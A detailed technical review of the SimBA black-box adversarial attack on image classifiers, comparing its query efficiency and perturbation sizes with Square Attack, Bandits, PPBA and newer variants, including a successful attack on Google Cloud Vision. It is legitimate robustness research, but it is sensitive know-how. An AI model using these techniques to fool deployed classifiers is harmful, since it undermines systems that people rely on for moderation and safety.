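Guo and colleagues also plotted the success rate against the number of queries. SimBA's curve rose much faster than the QL attack's in both the untargeted and targeted tests. Such a curve is more informative than a mean because it shows the success rate at every query budget. They did not plot one for Bandits-TD, although they considered it the strongest competing attack in the untargeted test.

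### Label-only attacks and their stopping points

The three label-only attacks had a harder task because they had no access to the classifier's scores. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this and included them for completeness. These attacks start with a change large enough to produce a wrong label and then shrink it, so their 100% success rate is guaranteed. They have no natural stopping point, and their query count depends on how small a perturbation the researcher wants.

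The query count for the low-frequency Boundary Attack depends heavily on when the attack is stopped. The table's figure of 30,000 matches the query limit that Guo and colleagues had set in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. In that paper, the attack needed only 2,926 queries to reach a mean norm of 6.98, a target chosen to match Opt-attack's mean norm. If the two figures come from comparable runs, the last 27,000 queries shortened the perturbation by only 9%. SimBA used an eighteenth of the 30,000 queries but more than half of the 2,926. Even against the earlier stopping point, SimBA used fewer queries and had a smaller mean norm, 3.98, but it was guided by the classifier's scores, which the Boundary Attack doesn't use.

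For Opt-attack, a different stopping point would have made SimBA look better. Its designers tested it on 100 ImageNet pictures and recorded three results:

| Opt-attack's mean queries | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|
| 71,100 | 6.98 |
| 127,086 | 4.71 |
| 237,342 | 3.11 |

Guo and colleagues copied the first result. The last result has almost the same norm as SimBA-DCT's, but SimBA-DCT needed about 185 times fewer queries.

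The Boundary Attack's figures come from the same 100-picture experiment. In Guo and colleagues' own implementation, the attack needed 14,217 queries to reach a norm of 6.98. The copied result has a somewhat smaller norm, 5.98, but needed 123,407 queries, almost nine times as many. Some of that difference may come from the software or the choice of pictures, so the higher count is a poor measure of how many queries the Boundary Attack requires.

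### Targeted attacks

| Targeted attack | Network | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QL attack | ResNet-50 | 20,614 | 11.39 | 98.7% |
| AutoZOOM | Inception v3 | 13,525 | 26.74 | 100% |
| SimBA | ResNet-50 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| SimBA-DCT | ResNet-50 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

The gaps are smaller here. AutoZOOM is the hardest to compare with SimBA, because Guo and colleagues copied its figures from a test on a different network, Inception v3. That network takes larger pictures, so the same average change per colour value gives a norm about a third larger than on ResNet-50. Adjusting for this would bring AutoZOOM's norm down to about 20, still twice SimBA's. The number of queries can't be adjusted in a similar way, because Guo and colleagues did not run a targeted SimBA attack on Inception v3. On CIFAR-10's much smaller pictures, they quote a mean of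 259 queries for AutoZOOM, fewer than SimBA's 322, but AutoZOOM's norm is 3.53, compared with 2.04 for SimBA.

The QL attack's norm depends on its cap on the change to any one colour value. Ilyas and colleagues set this cap at 0.05. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo and colleagues set it at 0.03, and the attack averaged 31,879 queries with a mean norm of 6.85. The SimBA paper's mean norm for the attack, 11.39, is larger than 6.85 by almost exactly the ratio of 0.05 to 0.03, so that paper probably used the looser cap. This would have saved the QL attack about a third of its queries but made its perturbations larger.

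The low-frequency version of the QL attack is a closer comparison for SimBA-DCT, since both attacks drew their changes from low frequencies and targeted random labels on ResNet-50. With the 0.03 cap, the QL version averaged 17,558 queries and a norm of 6.92, and it succeeded on 98.6% of pictures. SimBA-DCT used half as many queries and had almost the same mean norm, 7.04, but it failed slightly more often.

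This comparison is still inexact because the two ResNet-50 models came from different software libraries and only the QL attack had to obey a cap. But since the norms were matched and both attacks could use low frequencies, a factor of about two is probably a better estimate of SimBA-DCT's advantage over the QL attack than the larger factors in the untargeted table.

### DenseNet-121 and Inception v3

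Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3, to check that the results did not depend on ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 was about as vulnerable as ResNet-50. SimBA fooled it on almost every picture within 6,000 queries, and SimBA-DCT did so within 4,000. Inception v3 was much harder to attack, and some pictures took more than 10,000 queries. Both versions succeeded at a high rate on all three networks within 20,000 queries.

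Inception v3 may be harder to attack partly because it uses larger pictures. When a gradient of the same length is spread over more colour values, the slope along each pixel direction is typically lower, so SimBA would need to keep about a third more steps to lower the score by the same amount. The rest of the difficulty presumably comes from the network itself.

Other attacks have the same difficulty. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* tested six attacks with a cap on the norm, and all six succeeded less often on Inception v3 than on ResNet-50 or VGG-16, an older convolutional network. A fixed L2 cap is also stricter on larger pictures, since it allows less change per colour value.

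### The Google Cloud Vision test

Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision. Because the service returned scores for only some labels, they changed the goal of the attack to removing the picture's original top three labels from the list it returned. At each step, SimBA kept a change if it lowered the highest score among those three labels.

In one example, the service first labelled a photograph of camera equipment "camera accessory", with a score of 87%. The attack moved two wrong labels that were already on the service's list to the top, raising "weapon" from 53% to 94% and "gun" from 61% to 94%.

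On 50 random pictures, SimBA succeeded about 70% of the time after 5,000 calls, compared with 25% for the low-frequency Boundary Attack. At Google's price, 5,000 calls cost $7.50 per picture. With so few pictures, SimBA's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 81%, but the gap between the two attacks is too large to be due to chance.

This test compared SimBA only with the low-frequency Boundary Attack. Guo and colleagues chose that attack because they considered it the most query-efficient of the earlier ones, although their own ImageNet table lists far fewer queries for Bandits-TD. They counted a Boundary Attack run as successful if the norm of its perturbation was no larger than the largest among SimBA's successes. This standard was generous to the Boundary Attack, but only SimBA could use the classifier's scores.

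Earlier work had shown attacks on the service using individual pictures. Ilyas and colleagues, for instance, made it label a photograph of skiers "dog". The SimBA test was more informative because it measured the success rate on a random sample of pictures.

The result describes Google's service in 2019, and later attacks on it used other methods:

- *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* reports a test with the same goal of removing the top three labels. Its attack, which also uses scores and low-frequency cosine waves, succeeded on 84% of 50 pictures. The successful runs averaged 314 queries, with a limit of 16/255 on the change to any colour value.
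- In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack that used 20 surrogate models changed the top label on 91% of 100 pictures, with an average of only 2.9 queries. Changing one label is an easier goal than removing three.

These results suggest that the service remained vulnerable after 2019, but they do not show how SimBA would have performed on it.

### A later test through a cloud service

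The closest later test of SimBA used a research service instead of a commercial one. In *Distributed Black-box Attack*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) built DeepAPI, a cloud service that runs VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. They argued that many earlier tests, including SimBA's, had given attackers an unfair advantage by applying the perturbation after shrinking the picture to the network's input size and by skipping JPEG compression, which can erase part of a perturbation. The criticism applies less to the Google test, where Guo and colleagues had to submit image files to the service. A screenshot of their camera example shows a BMP file, a format that normally stores pixels without JPEG's losses.

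Wu and colleagues also measured that a single call to Google Cloud Vision took about 0.45 seconds, so 5,000 calls in sequence would take about 37 minutes. Because SimBA normally needs the result of each query before making its next change, they wrote a version that tests a batch of directions at the same time and then adds up the useful changes.

In their main comparison, the ordinary version of SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of 1,000 pictures within 1,000 queries. It did about as badly on the same networks running locally, so the cloud service cannot explain the low rate. A more likely cause is the limit of 0.05 on the change to any colour value. The pixel version changes at most one colour value per query, so after 1,000 queries the perturbation's norm is at most 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6, compared with SimBA's mean of 3.98 in the 2019 untargeted test.

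## How has SimBA held up as a baseline?

SimBA has no built-in limit on the size of its perturbation, but most later comparisons impose one, like the limit of 0.05 per colour value that held SimBA back in the cloud test. Under such limits, SimBA usually does worse than newer attacks, by a margin that depends on the step size and on how the researchers count failed runs.

### A retest with a norm cap

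Andriushchenko and colleagues retested SimBA-DCT in the paper, first posted in 2019, that introduced Square Attack. Unlike SimBA, Square Attack starts with a perturbation of the maximum allowed norm and then revises it in square patches.

The retest ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L2 cap of 5 on the perturbation and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. SimBA-DCT used the settings from its own 2019 comparison with Bandits-TD, including the step size of 0.2. Because SimBA cannot enforce a cap, a run counted as a success only if the final perturbation had an L2 norm below 5. The means and medians below cover successful runs only.

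| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 564 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939 | 392 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 467 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 10.2% | 511 | 196 |
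| VGG-16 | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452 | 360 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 109 |

On Inception v3 and ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT has both the highest failure rate and the lowest mean number of queries. The low mean is misleading because Square Attack also succeeded on many of the pictures on which SimBA-DCT failed, and it needed many queries for those. On the pictures for which all three attacks fooled ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT needed a mean of 563 queries (median 446) and Square Attack needed 287 (median 116). Square Attack also needed about half as many queries on average on the other two networks.

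The retest also changes the comparison with Bandits. In the original table, SimBA-DCT had a higher success rate than Bandits-TD, but the cap applied only to Bandits-TD. With the same cap on both, SimBA-DCT's success rate on ResNet-50 was 87.3%, lower than the 93.2% for Bandits.

It is unclear whether a software fault also affected the 2019 comparison between SimBA and Bandits. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published Bandits code chose its test pictures without first standardising their colour values, a step the networks required. With the fault fixed, Bandits failed on 6.8% of ResNet-50 pictures, compared with 9.7% in the original Bandits paper.

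SimBA-DCT originally failed on 2.2% of pictures with no cap on the perturbation's norm, compared with 12.7% under a cap of 5. If the two samples are comparable, about a tenth of the pictures needed a perturbation with a norm above 5.

### Why the cap hurts SimBA

At a step size of 0.2, SimBA's perturbation reaches the norm cap of 5 after 625 kept steps, which take roughly 1,000 queries along low-frequency cosine directions. Any further step would exceed the cap, and SimBA cannot undo earlier steps to shorten the perturbation. In the retest, SimBA-DCT could therefore use only about a tenth of its 10,000 queries.

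The published results fit this estimate. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that SimBA's success rate levelled off during the run while the other two attacks kept improving, and they gave the same explanation. SimBA-DCT's means are also close to its medians, because it had no chance of succeeding very late. Some of Square Attack's successes on ResNet-50 did come very late, which raised its mean to more than three times its median.

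SimBA is also at a disadvantage at the start of a run. It spends its first query on the unaltered picture, and its early perturbations are far smaller than the cap allows. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, reports that Square Attack, which uses the full allowance immediately, fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of pictures with its first query. That test limited the change to each colour value instead of the L2 norm, and large random patterns are especially effective under such a limit.

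A smaller step size would have let SimBA-DCT use more of its budget. At a fixed norm, shorter steps have a greater total length, which increases the expected drop in the true-class score. With steps of 0.05, the budget would run out after about 6,500 kept steps. Their total length would be about 325, which is 2.6 times what steps of 0.2 allow. The gain in practice would be smaller because the later steps would use higher-frequency waves, which are probably less effective.

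The drawback is slower progress on easy pictures, so a smaller step size lowers the failure rate but raises the mean number of queries.

A targeted test in the same paper suggests how much the step size matters. This time the researchers searched for a good value and chose 0.03. They attacked Inception v3 on 200 pictures, with the same cap of 5 and a budget of 60,000 queries:

| Targeted attack on Inception v3 | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
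|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
| SimBA-DCT | 25.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |
| Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

SimBA-DCT was the slowest of the three, but it failed on 16 fewer images out of 200 than Square Attack, a difference that could partly be due to chance.

On the same network and under the same cap, SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of pictures when any wrong label would do, but on only 25.5% when it had to produce a particular one. The untargeted failure rate should be the lower of the two, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. The larger budget for targeted attacks cannot explain this alone, since a run with steps of 0.2 reaches the cap after about 1,000 queries. The untargeted failure rate therefore reflects the step size as much as SimBA's search method.

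### Where small perturbations are the aim

SimBA's perturbations are often well below the cap on their norm, unlike Square Attack's, but a capped test doesn't measure this difference. SimBA-DCT's median of 467 queries on ResNet-50 corresponds to about 300 kept steps and a norm of about 3.5. For half of the images on which it fooled the classifier, its perturbation was therefore at most about 70% as long as Square Attack's.

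An attacker who wants the smallest possible change has to choose the cap in advance with Square Attack. If the cap is too low for a picture, the attack runs out of queries and fails, and if it is too high, the change is larger than necessary. The attacker could start with a high cap and repeat the attack with lower ones, but each repetition uses more queries. SimBA doesn't need a cap. It was the only norm-minimising attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues included, because the others need far more queries.

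Square Attack still works under tighter limits. With the limit on each colour value lowered from 0.05 to 4/255 (about 0.016), it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of pictures, but its mean number of queries rose from 73 to 652. A fair comparison for small perturbations would therefore run Square Attack at several L2 caps and plot both attacks' success rates at each combination of norm and number of queries. The retest compares the two only at a norm of 5.

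### A classifier trained to resist attacks

SimBA did much worse on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for which Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen pixel directions. The classifier's adversarial training covered changes with a limited L-infinity norm, but this test limited the L2 norm. The table gives the robust accuracy, the percentage of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. PGD is a standard white-box attack that follows the gradient, here from one random starting point or from 100.

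| Attack | Norm 2.0 | Norm 2.5 | Norm 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The gap of 71 percentage points at norm 2.0 is too large to be due to chance. Over ten runs of Square Attack with different random seeds, robust accuracy at that norm had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

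Default settings can't explain the result either, because the researchers had tuned SimBA for this test. The step size they chose, 0.5, lets SimBA keep only 16 steps at norm 2.0 and 36 at norm 3.0. The image has 784 pixels, so even a run that tries both signs for every pixel ends after 1,569 queries, less than a sixth of the 10,000 allowed.

With steps of about 0.07, SimBA could have changed every pixel without exceeding a norm of 2.0. The search presumably did not select such small steps because they barely changed this classifier's scores. PGD's results are consistent with this, since a single PGD run with full access to the gradient did little better than SimBA, and at norm 3.0 the two were almost level. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute PGD's weakness to gradient masking, in which the gradient at the current image poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. SimBA does not compute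 a gradient, but each change it adds to its perturbation must lower the score on its own, whereas Square Attack tests large changes directly.

The result is also a reason not to use SimBA to certify a defence. A developer who tested this classifier with SimBA alone would conclude that it withstands attacks of norm 2.0 on 87.6% of pictures, but the true figure is no higher than 16.7%.

### How the counting rule changes the ranking

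Researchers who compare attacks have to decide how to count failed runs, whether to cap the perturbation and how much to tune each attack. Each decision can change which attack wins. For example, suppose two attacks each try to fool a classifier on four pictures, with the perturbation capped at 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Attack A builds up its perturbation in steps of 0.2, and attack B uses the full 5 from the start.

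| Picture | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 queries | 100 queries |
| 2 | 500 queries | 200 queries |
| 3 | 600 queries | 300 queries |
| 4 | fails at the cap | 5,000 queries |

Without the cap, attack A would have fooled the classifier on picture 4 after 1,800 queries, with a perturbation of norm 6.9. Halving its step size would double its queries on every picture but divide the norm by √2. The perturbation for picture 4 would then have norm 4.9, just inside the cap.

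| Rule | Attack A | Attack B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 500 | 1,400 | A |
| Mean over pictures where both succeed | 500 | 200 | B |
| Mean, with a failure counted as 10,000 queries | 2,875 | 1,400 | B |
| Median over successes | 500 | 250 | B |
| Mean with no cap | 825 | 1,400 | A |
| Mean with A's step size halved | 1,650 | 1,400 | B |

The last row makes attack A look worse by its mean, although it now succeeds on every picture.

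The real figures for ResNet-50 are just as sensitive. The first and third rows below come directly from the retest, and the other two are calculated from its means and failure rates.

| Rule, ResNet-50 | Bandits | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 939 | 582 | 616 |
| Mean, with failures counted as 10,000 queries | 1,555 | 1,778 | 682 |
| Median over successes | 392 | 467 | 170 |
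| Mean over successes, divided by success rate | 1,008 | 667 | 620 |

SimBA-DCT ranks first under one rule, second under another and last under the remaining two. Counting its failures at the full budget is arguably too harsh, because an attacker could stop the run once the perturbation reaches the cap. If each failure counted as 1,000 queries, SimBA-DCT's mean over all pictures would be about 635, slightly below Square Attack's 682. But this count would favour SimBA-DCT, since an attacker could also stop Square Attack's slow runs early.

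None of these numbers can replace the success rate at each query budget. Averages over the images that all the compared attacks fool are useful for comparing speed, but they leave out the images that only some of the attacks fool.

### What a benchmark and a review add

*BlackboxBench*, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, runs 16 score-based attacks under common conditions. It groups SimBA with Square Attack, BABIES and two others as random-search methods, and Square Attack performs best in that group. The best score-based attacks overall combine queries with surrogate models. The retest also ranked Square Attack above SimBA, but some of its complications apply here too. The benchmark's means and medians cover only successful runs, so they have to be read with the success rates. Zheng and colleagues also ran most attacks under both L2 and L-infinity limits, including some designed for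 only one of them. An L-infinity limit suits the pixel version of SimBA poorly, as its low success rate in the cloud test suggests.

Zheng and colleagues also repeated their benchmark tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with one picture per category. The average results barely changed between sets, although results for individual pictures varied widely. Rankings from a thousand pictures are therefore fairly dependable, but a test on a few dozen could favour an attack by luck.

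The choice of network matters more. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier to attack than ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Many of SimBA's best-known results come from attacks on ResNet-50, a fairly easy target.

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that many papers compare a new attack with older ones that have less information to work with. For example, ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogate models, needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first built adversarial examples against the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the pictures where none of these examples fooled the target. The average fell to 117 queries, less than a tenth of what ODS-RGF needed.

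If a new attack uses surrogate models and beats plain SimBA, the surrogates may account for the entire improvement. A fairer comparison would also let SimBA skip the images for which the surrogates' adversarial examples already fool the target model. Likewise, an attack restricted to low frequencies should be compared with SimBA-DCT rather than the pixel version.

Suya and colleagues list SimBA and Square Attack as the state of the art for producing perturbations within a norm limit, though they did not test SimBA. The retest supports this description for Square Attack, but not for SimBA in untargeted attacks.

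The review also recommends testing attacks in harder settings, such as targeted attacks, tight limits and adversarially trained networks, because almost every attack succeeds in the easy ones. SimBA's ranking would depend on which of these settings was used. It did better than Square Attack in the targeted test on Inception v3 but far worse on the adversarially trained digit classifier.

The other recommendation is to measure the attacker's computing time as well as the number of queries. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks, BayesOpt and RayS. BayesOpt succeeded more often than RayS when few queries were available, but it needs so much local computation that RayS did better in the same amount of time. SimBA should do well by this measure, since it only generates one direction and adds it to the image between queries.

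### SimBA as a tool for correcting mistakes

*Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) used SimBA to correct a classifier's mistakes, and its results depended heavily on that choice of attack. The paper considers people whose pictures an online platform often mislabels. Each person could run a targeted attack on their own picture, with the correct label as the target. Alternatively, a group could pool its queries, train a copy of the platform's classifier on the answers, and use the copy to compute one corrective perturbation for each category. Anyone with a picture in that category could then apply the perturbation without further queries.

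The researchers tested both approaches on 1,000 images from the CIFAR-100 categories the classifier handled worst. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They chose the pixel version of SimBA for the individual attacks because it needs only the score of the target label and the predicted label. Each person stopped when the label was correct or they reached a fixed query limit, and failed attempts counted as using the full limit.

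| Query limit per person | Accuracy with SimBA | Accuracy with pooling | Total queries with SimBA | Total queries with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.4% | 66.4% | 425,414 | 1,508 |
| 700 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 574,971 | 1,869 |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 1,508,935 | 14,293 |
| 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | 2,303,648 | 22,000 |

At a limit of 700 queries, the individual attacks used 308 times as many queries in total as the group. The ratio fell to about 105 at a limit of 2,500. Above that limit, SimBA became more accurate than pooling because it can fit a perturbation to each picture, whereas the group's perturbation has to work for a whole category.

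Bhange and colleagues then replaced SimBA with Square Attack. With a limit of 500 queries per person, a group needed 37 contributing members (up to 18,500 queries in total) to match the accuracy of individual attacks, compared with only 3 (up to 1,500 queries) for SimBA.

The saving in total queries must also have shrunk. At this limit, 1,000 individual users running SimBA spent 282 times as many queries as the group. With Square Attack, they could spend at most 500,000 queries in total, and a group of 37 implies a pool of more than about 18,000, so the ratio is at most about 28. Pooling still saves queries, but at least nine-tenths of its apparent advantage at this limit came from using SimBA as the individual attack.

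Even 28 may be too high. The study's version of Square Attack tried to widen the gap between the target label's score and the highest other score, a goal that Square Attack's designers had found inefficient for targeted attacks. They had recommended a different goal, and using it might have reduced the group's advantage further. Bhange and colleagues acknowledge that stronger individual attacks would reduce this advantage, but still call their main comparison a conservative estimate of it. The comparison seems more likely to overstate the advantage, since a weak individual attack makes the group look better.

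### When is beating SimBA informative?

SimBA is a fair baseline for a new score-based attack that aims for small perturbations and has no surrogate models, because both attacks have the same information and the same goal. A more complicated method is hard to justify if it needs more queries than SimBA and also changes the image more. Researchers can also use SimBA to test one change at a time, such as a new set of directions, while leaving the rest of the loop as it is.

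Under a norm cap, the comparison is informative only if the researcher adapts the step size. A reasonable starting point is the step size at which SimBA reaches the cap just as the budget runs out. If a share u of directions has a useful sign and each direction costs 1.5 queries, a budget of B queries yields uB/1.5 kept steps, and the step size is

ε = ρ √(1.5 / (uB))

With a cap of 5, a budget of 10,000 queries and a 98% share of useful directions, as measured for low-frequency waves, this gives a step size of about 0.06, less than a third of the usual 0.2. The researcher could then try a few nearby values on a separate set of pictures. Until someone repeats the untargeted retest this way, it will be unclear how much of Square Attack's lead comes from better search and how much from SimBA's step size.

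Beating SimBA with its default step size under a cap shows little, particularly if the query budget is much larger than the thousand or so queries SimBA can use. The same is true if the new attack has surrogate models and SimBA has none, or if the paper reports only the mean over successful runs. A paper that claims to advance the state of the art for capped attacks also needs to beat Square Attack. SimBA is too weak to use alone to measure a classifier's robustness, as the results on the digit classifier showed even after careful tuning.

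## How have later attacks changed the choice of directions?

SimBA can draw its steps from any orthonormal basis, but Guo and colleagues tested only pixels and cosine waves. Among later attacks, PPBA changes many waves at once, BABIES varies the step length, and an attack published in May 2026 changes the score used to decide whether to keep a step. Others compute their directions from a surrogate model, which gives them more information than SimBA has.

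### Moving many waves at once

SimBA-DCT tests one cosine coefficient at a time and never returns to it. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPBA, which changes a set of coefficients with every query and uses the outcomes to guide later changes. PPBA works with 1,500 low-frequency coefficients for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3.

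In each query, PPBA moves every coefficient by −ρ, 0 or +ρ, with ρ = 0.01. It keeps the whole combination if the gap between the true-class score and the highest other score shrinks. For each coefficient and each of the three moves v, it counts how often a query containing that move succeeded (e) and how often it failed (i), starting both counts at 1. The success rate of a move is

R(v) = e(v) / (e(v) + i(v))

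and PPBA chooses the next move with probability

P(v) = R(v) / (R(−ρ) + R(0) + R(+ρ))

PPBA starts by giving each of a coefficient's three possible moves, −ρ, 0 and +ρ, a probability of one third. If their success rates are later 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the probabilities become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. PPBA still sometimes tries the least successful move, so unlike SimBA it can reverse a change that has stopped helping. The success rates are noisy, though, because each query tests 1,500 or more moves together.

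On average, the loss is no steeper along a random mixture of waves than along a single wave from the same block, so moving many waves at once should not save queries by itself. Li and colleagues' tests of PRBA, a version that always gives the three moves equal probability, provide a check on this. The table shows the success rate and mean number of queries on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a norm cap of 5. Failed runs count as 2,000 queries, the limit per picture.

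| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 87.0%, 779 | 88.5%, 722 | 61.2%, 1,181 |
| PRBA (equal probabilities) | 82.9%, 790 | 88.5%, 663 | 62.1%, 1,118 |
| PPBA (learned probabilities) | 84.8%, 668 | 90.3%, 548 | 65.3%, 1,051 |

PPBA needs 11% to 24% fewer queries than SimBA-DCT. On ResNet-50, this advantage comes entirely from learning from past queries, because PRBA, which does not learn from them, needs about as many queries as SimBA-DCT. On the other two networks, PRBA is already slightly better than SimBA-DCT, perhaps because it can reverse its steps and shrinks its perturbation to the cap when the perturbation exceeds it.

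This comparison is fairer to SimBA than the capped retest by Andriushchenko and colleagues. That retest allowed 10,000 queries, most of which SimBA-DCT could not use. SimBA-DCT's success rate on ResNet-50 was almost the same in the retest, at 87.3%.

PPBA's advantage in success rate is larger when each colour value can change by at most 0.05. Under that limit, PPBA fooled ResNet-50 on 96.6% of pictures, compared with 88.4% for SimBA-DCT.

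Li and colleagues also used their low-frequency coefficients in the QL attack, which raised its success rate on ResNet-50 from 52.0% to 79.2%. With a random projection instead of a low-frequency one, the success rate was 50.7%. This is further evidence that the choice of frequencies matters more than the smaller number of dimensions.

### Fitting a parabola to the scores

BABIES, the variant of SimBA by Tran and colleagues, keeps the cosine waves but varies how far it moves along them. It uses what Zheng and colleagues call quadratic interpolation: when both signs raise the score, it moves to the lowest point of a parabola fitted to the three scores it already has. Write p₀ for the recorded true-class score, and p₊ and p₋ for the scores after a step of +ε and −ε. The lowest point lies at

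α = ε (p₋ − p₊) / (2(p₊ + p₋ − 2p₀))

and the score there is below p₀ by

(p₊ − p₋)² / (8(p₊ + p₋ − 2p₀))

The benefit is small, because the formulas limit the move to half a normal step and the predicted drop to an eighth of the larger of the two rises.

Directions where both signs raise the score are also rare among low-frequency waves, so most of the 30% saving that Tran and colleagues measured in targeted attacks probably comes from their other change, the adaptive step length.

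### Committing to one wrong label

An untargeted SimBA run keeps any change that lowers the true-class score, regardless of which other classes gain probability. Suppose a classifier scores a cat image as 0.40 cat, 0.35 fox and 0.25 dog, and a trial change shifts these scores to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. SimBA keeps the change because the cat score fell, even though cat's lead over the next label grew from 0.05 to 0.07.

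Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this problem class drift. To counter it, they run the untargeted attack briefly, find the wrong label with the highest score, and switch to a targeted attack on that label. The directions stay the same, but SimBA now keeps a change only if it raises the chosen label's score.

They tested the switch on 100 ImageNet pictures, changing each colour value by at most 8/255 and running at most 10,000 iterations, or about 14,000 to 15,000 queries. SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70% on ResNet-50, from 46% to 52% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and from 85% to 90% on ResNet-18, but by only one percentage point on AlexNet and VGG-16. The benefit on ResNet-50 was still clear when they repeated the test with five random seeds. On two adversarially trained networks, the switch made no significant difference.

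The choice of label matters: when SimBA aimed at a random wrong label instead, it succeeded on only 14% of the ResNet-50 pictures, far fewer than the ordinary untargeted version. But the attacker does not need the trial period to choose well. SimBA's small early steps never changed which wrong label scored highest, so the attack always switched to the runner-up from the unaltered picture, which SimBA's first query already returns. Aiming at that label from the start needs no extra queries and succeeded on 79% of pictures in a longer test, compared with 80% with the trial period.

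An attacker could also track the gap between the true label and the strongest wrong label throughout the run, as PPBA does. Square Attack gained nothing from the switch when it used such a gap, succeeding on 98.7% of pictures either way. Anyone who sees both labels' softmax probabilities can calculate the gap, because the difference between their logarithms equals the difference between the raw scores that the network computes before softmax. Tariolle and Yger argue that the gap is not always available because it requires the raw scores, but this objection holds only when the attacker can't see both probabilities. Comparing the switch with a gap-tracking version of SimBA would show whether fixing the label has any benefit of its own.

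### Searching inside a diffusion model

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (November 2026) applied SimBA and five other score-based attacks to the internal representation of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0. This diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in small steps. It works on a latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into a picture. The attacker therefore needs a generator but not a surrogate classifier.

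The procedure first turns the picture into a partly noisy latent by running the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards. It then runs those five steps forwards to remove the noise, and attacks the latent before the first step and after each one. Each of these six attacks can make at most 60 queries in one test and 120 in another, or 360 and 720 per picture. In the SimBA version, a trial step changes one number in the latent by 0.1, and SimBA keeps the change if the score of the top wrong label rises.

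SimBA was the weakest of the six attacks. Eleven classifiers averaged 89.4% accuracy on the original pictures. SimBA reduced this to 79.6% with 360 queries and 70.8% with 720. The best attack, which estimates a gradient from random directions and then shifts every latent number, reduced it to 21.3% and 12.1% with the same query counts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks do better when they change the whole latent at once. With 60 queries, SimBA can change at most 60 latent numbers, each by no more than 0.1, while the best attack can change every number in the latent by that amount. But SimBA can also step along cosine waves that span the latent, and testing it that way would show whether its search rule or the choice of basis caused the poor result.

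SimBA's images stayed closest to the originals on all seven similarity measures, but this is only weak evidence in its favour because most of the images did not fool the classifier.

Stable Diffusion converts a text prompt into a list of numbers that steers the denoising, and one variant of the attack uses some of its queries to search for a small change to those numbers. With this addition, SimBA reduced accuracy to 55.0% using at most 665 queries, compared with 70.8% when it used 720 queries on the latent alone.

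### Letting a surrogate choose the pixels

The pixel version of SimBA draws every colour value with equal probability, although a classifier may react strongly to some and hardly at all to others. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) introduced SimBA+ in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*. To find the values that matter, SimBA+ computes the gradient of a surrogate model and draws each value with a probability proportional to the absolute size of its entry in the gradient. It also blurs each change into a small spot, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar effects. The spots overlap, so the steps are no longer all perpendicular.

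The first-order calculation gives an idea of how much this could help. Let c be the list of the attacked classifier's slopes along the n pixel directions. A uniform draw has an average slope of ‖c‖₁/n. If the surrogate's gradient were identical to the attacked classifier's, a draw in proportion to |c| would have an average slope of ‖c‖₂²/‖c‖₁. The ratio of the two is

n‖c‖₂² / ‖c‖₁²

which is π/2, or about 1.57, when the slopes follow a bell curve. Even a perfect surrogate would then save only about 36% of the steps, though it would save more if a few pixels dominated the gradient. SimBA+ makes limited use of the surrogate because it ignores the signs in the surrogate's gradient and spends queries on finding them again.

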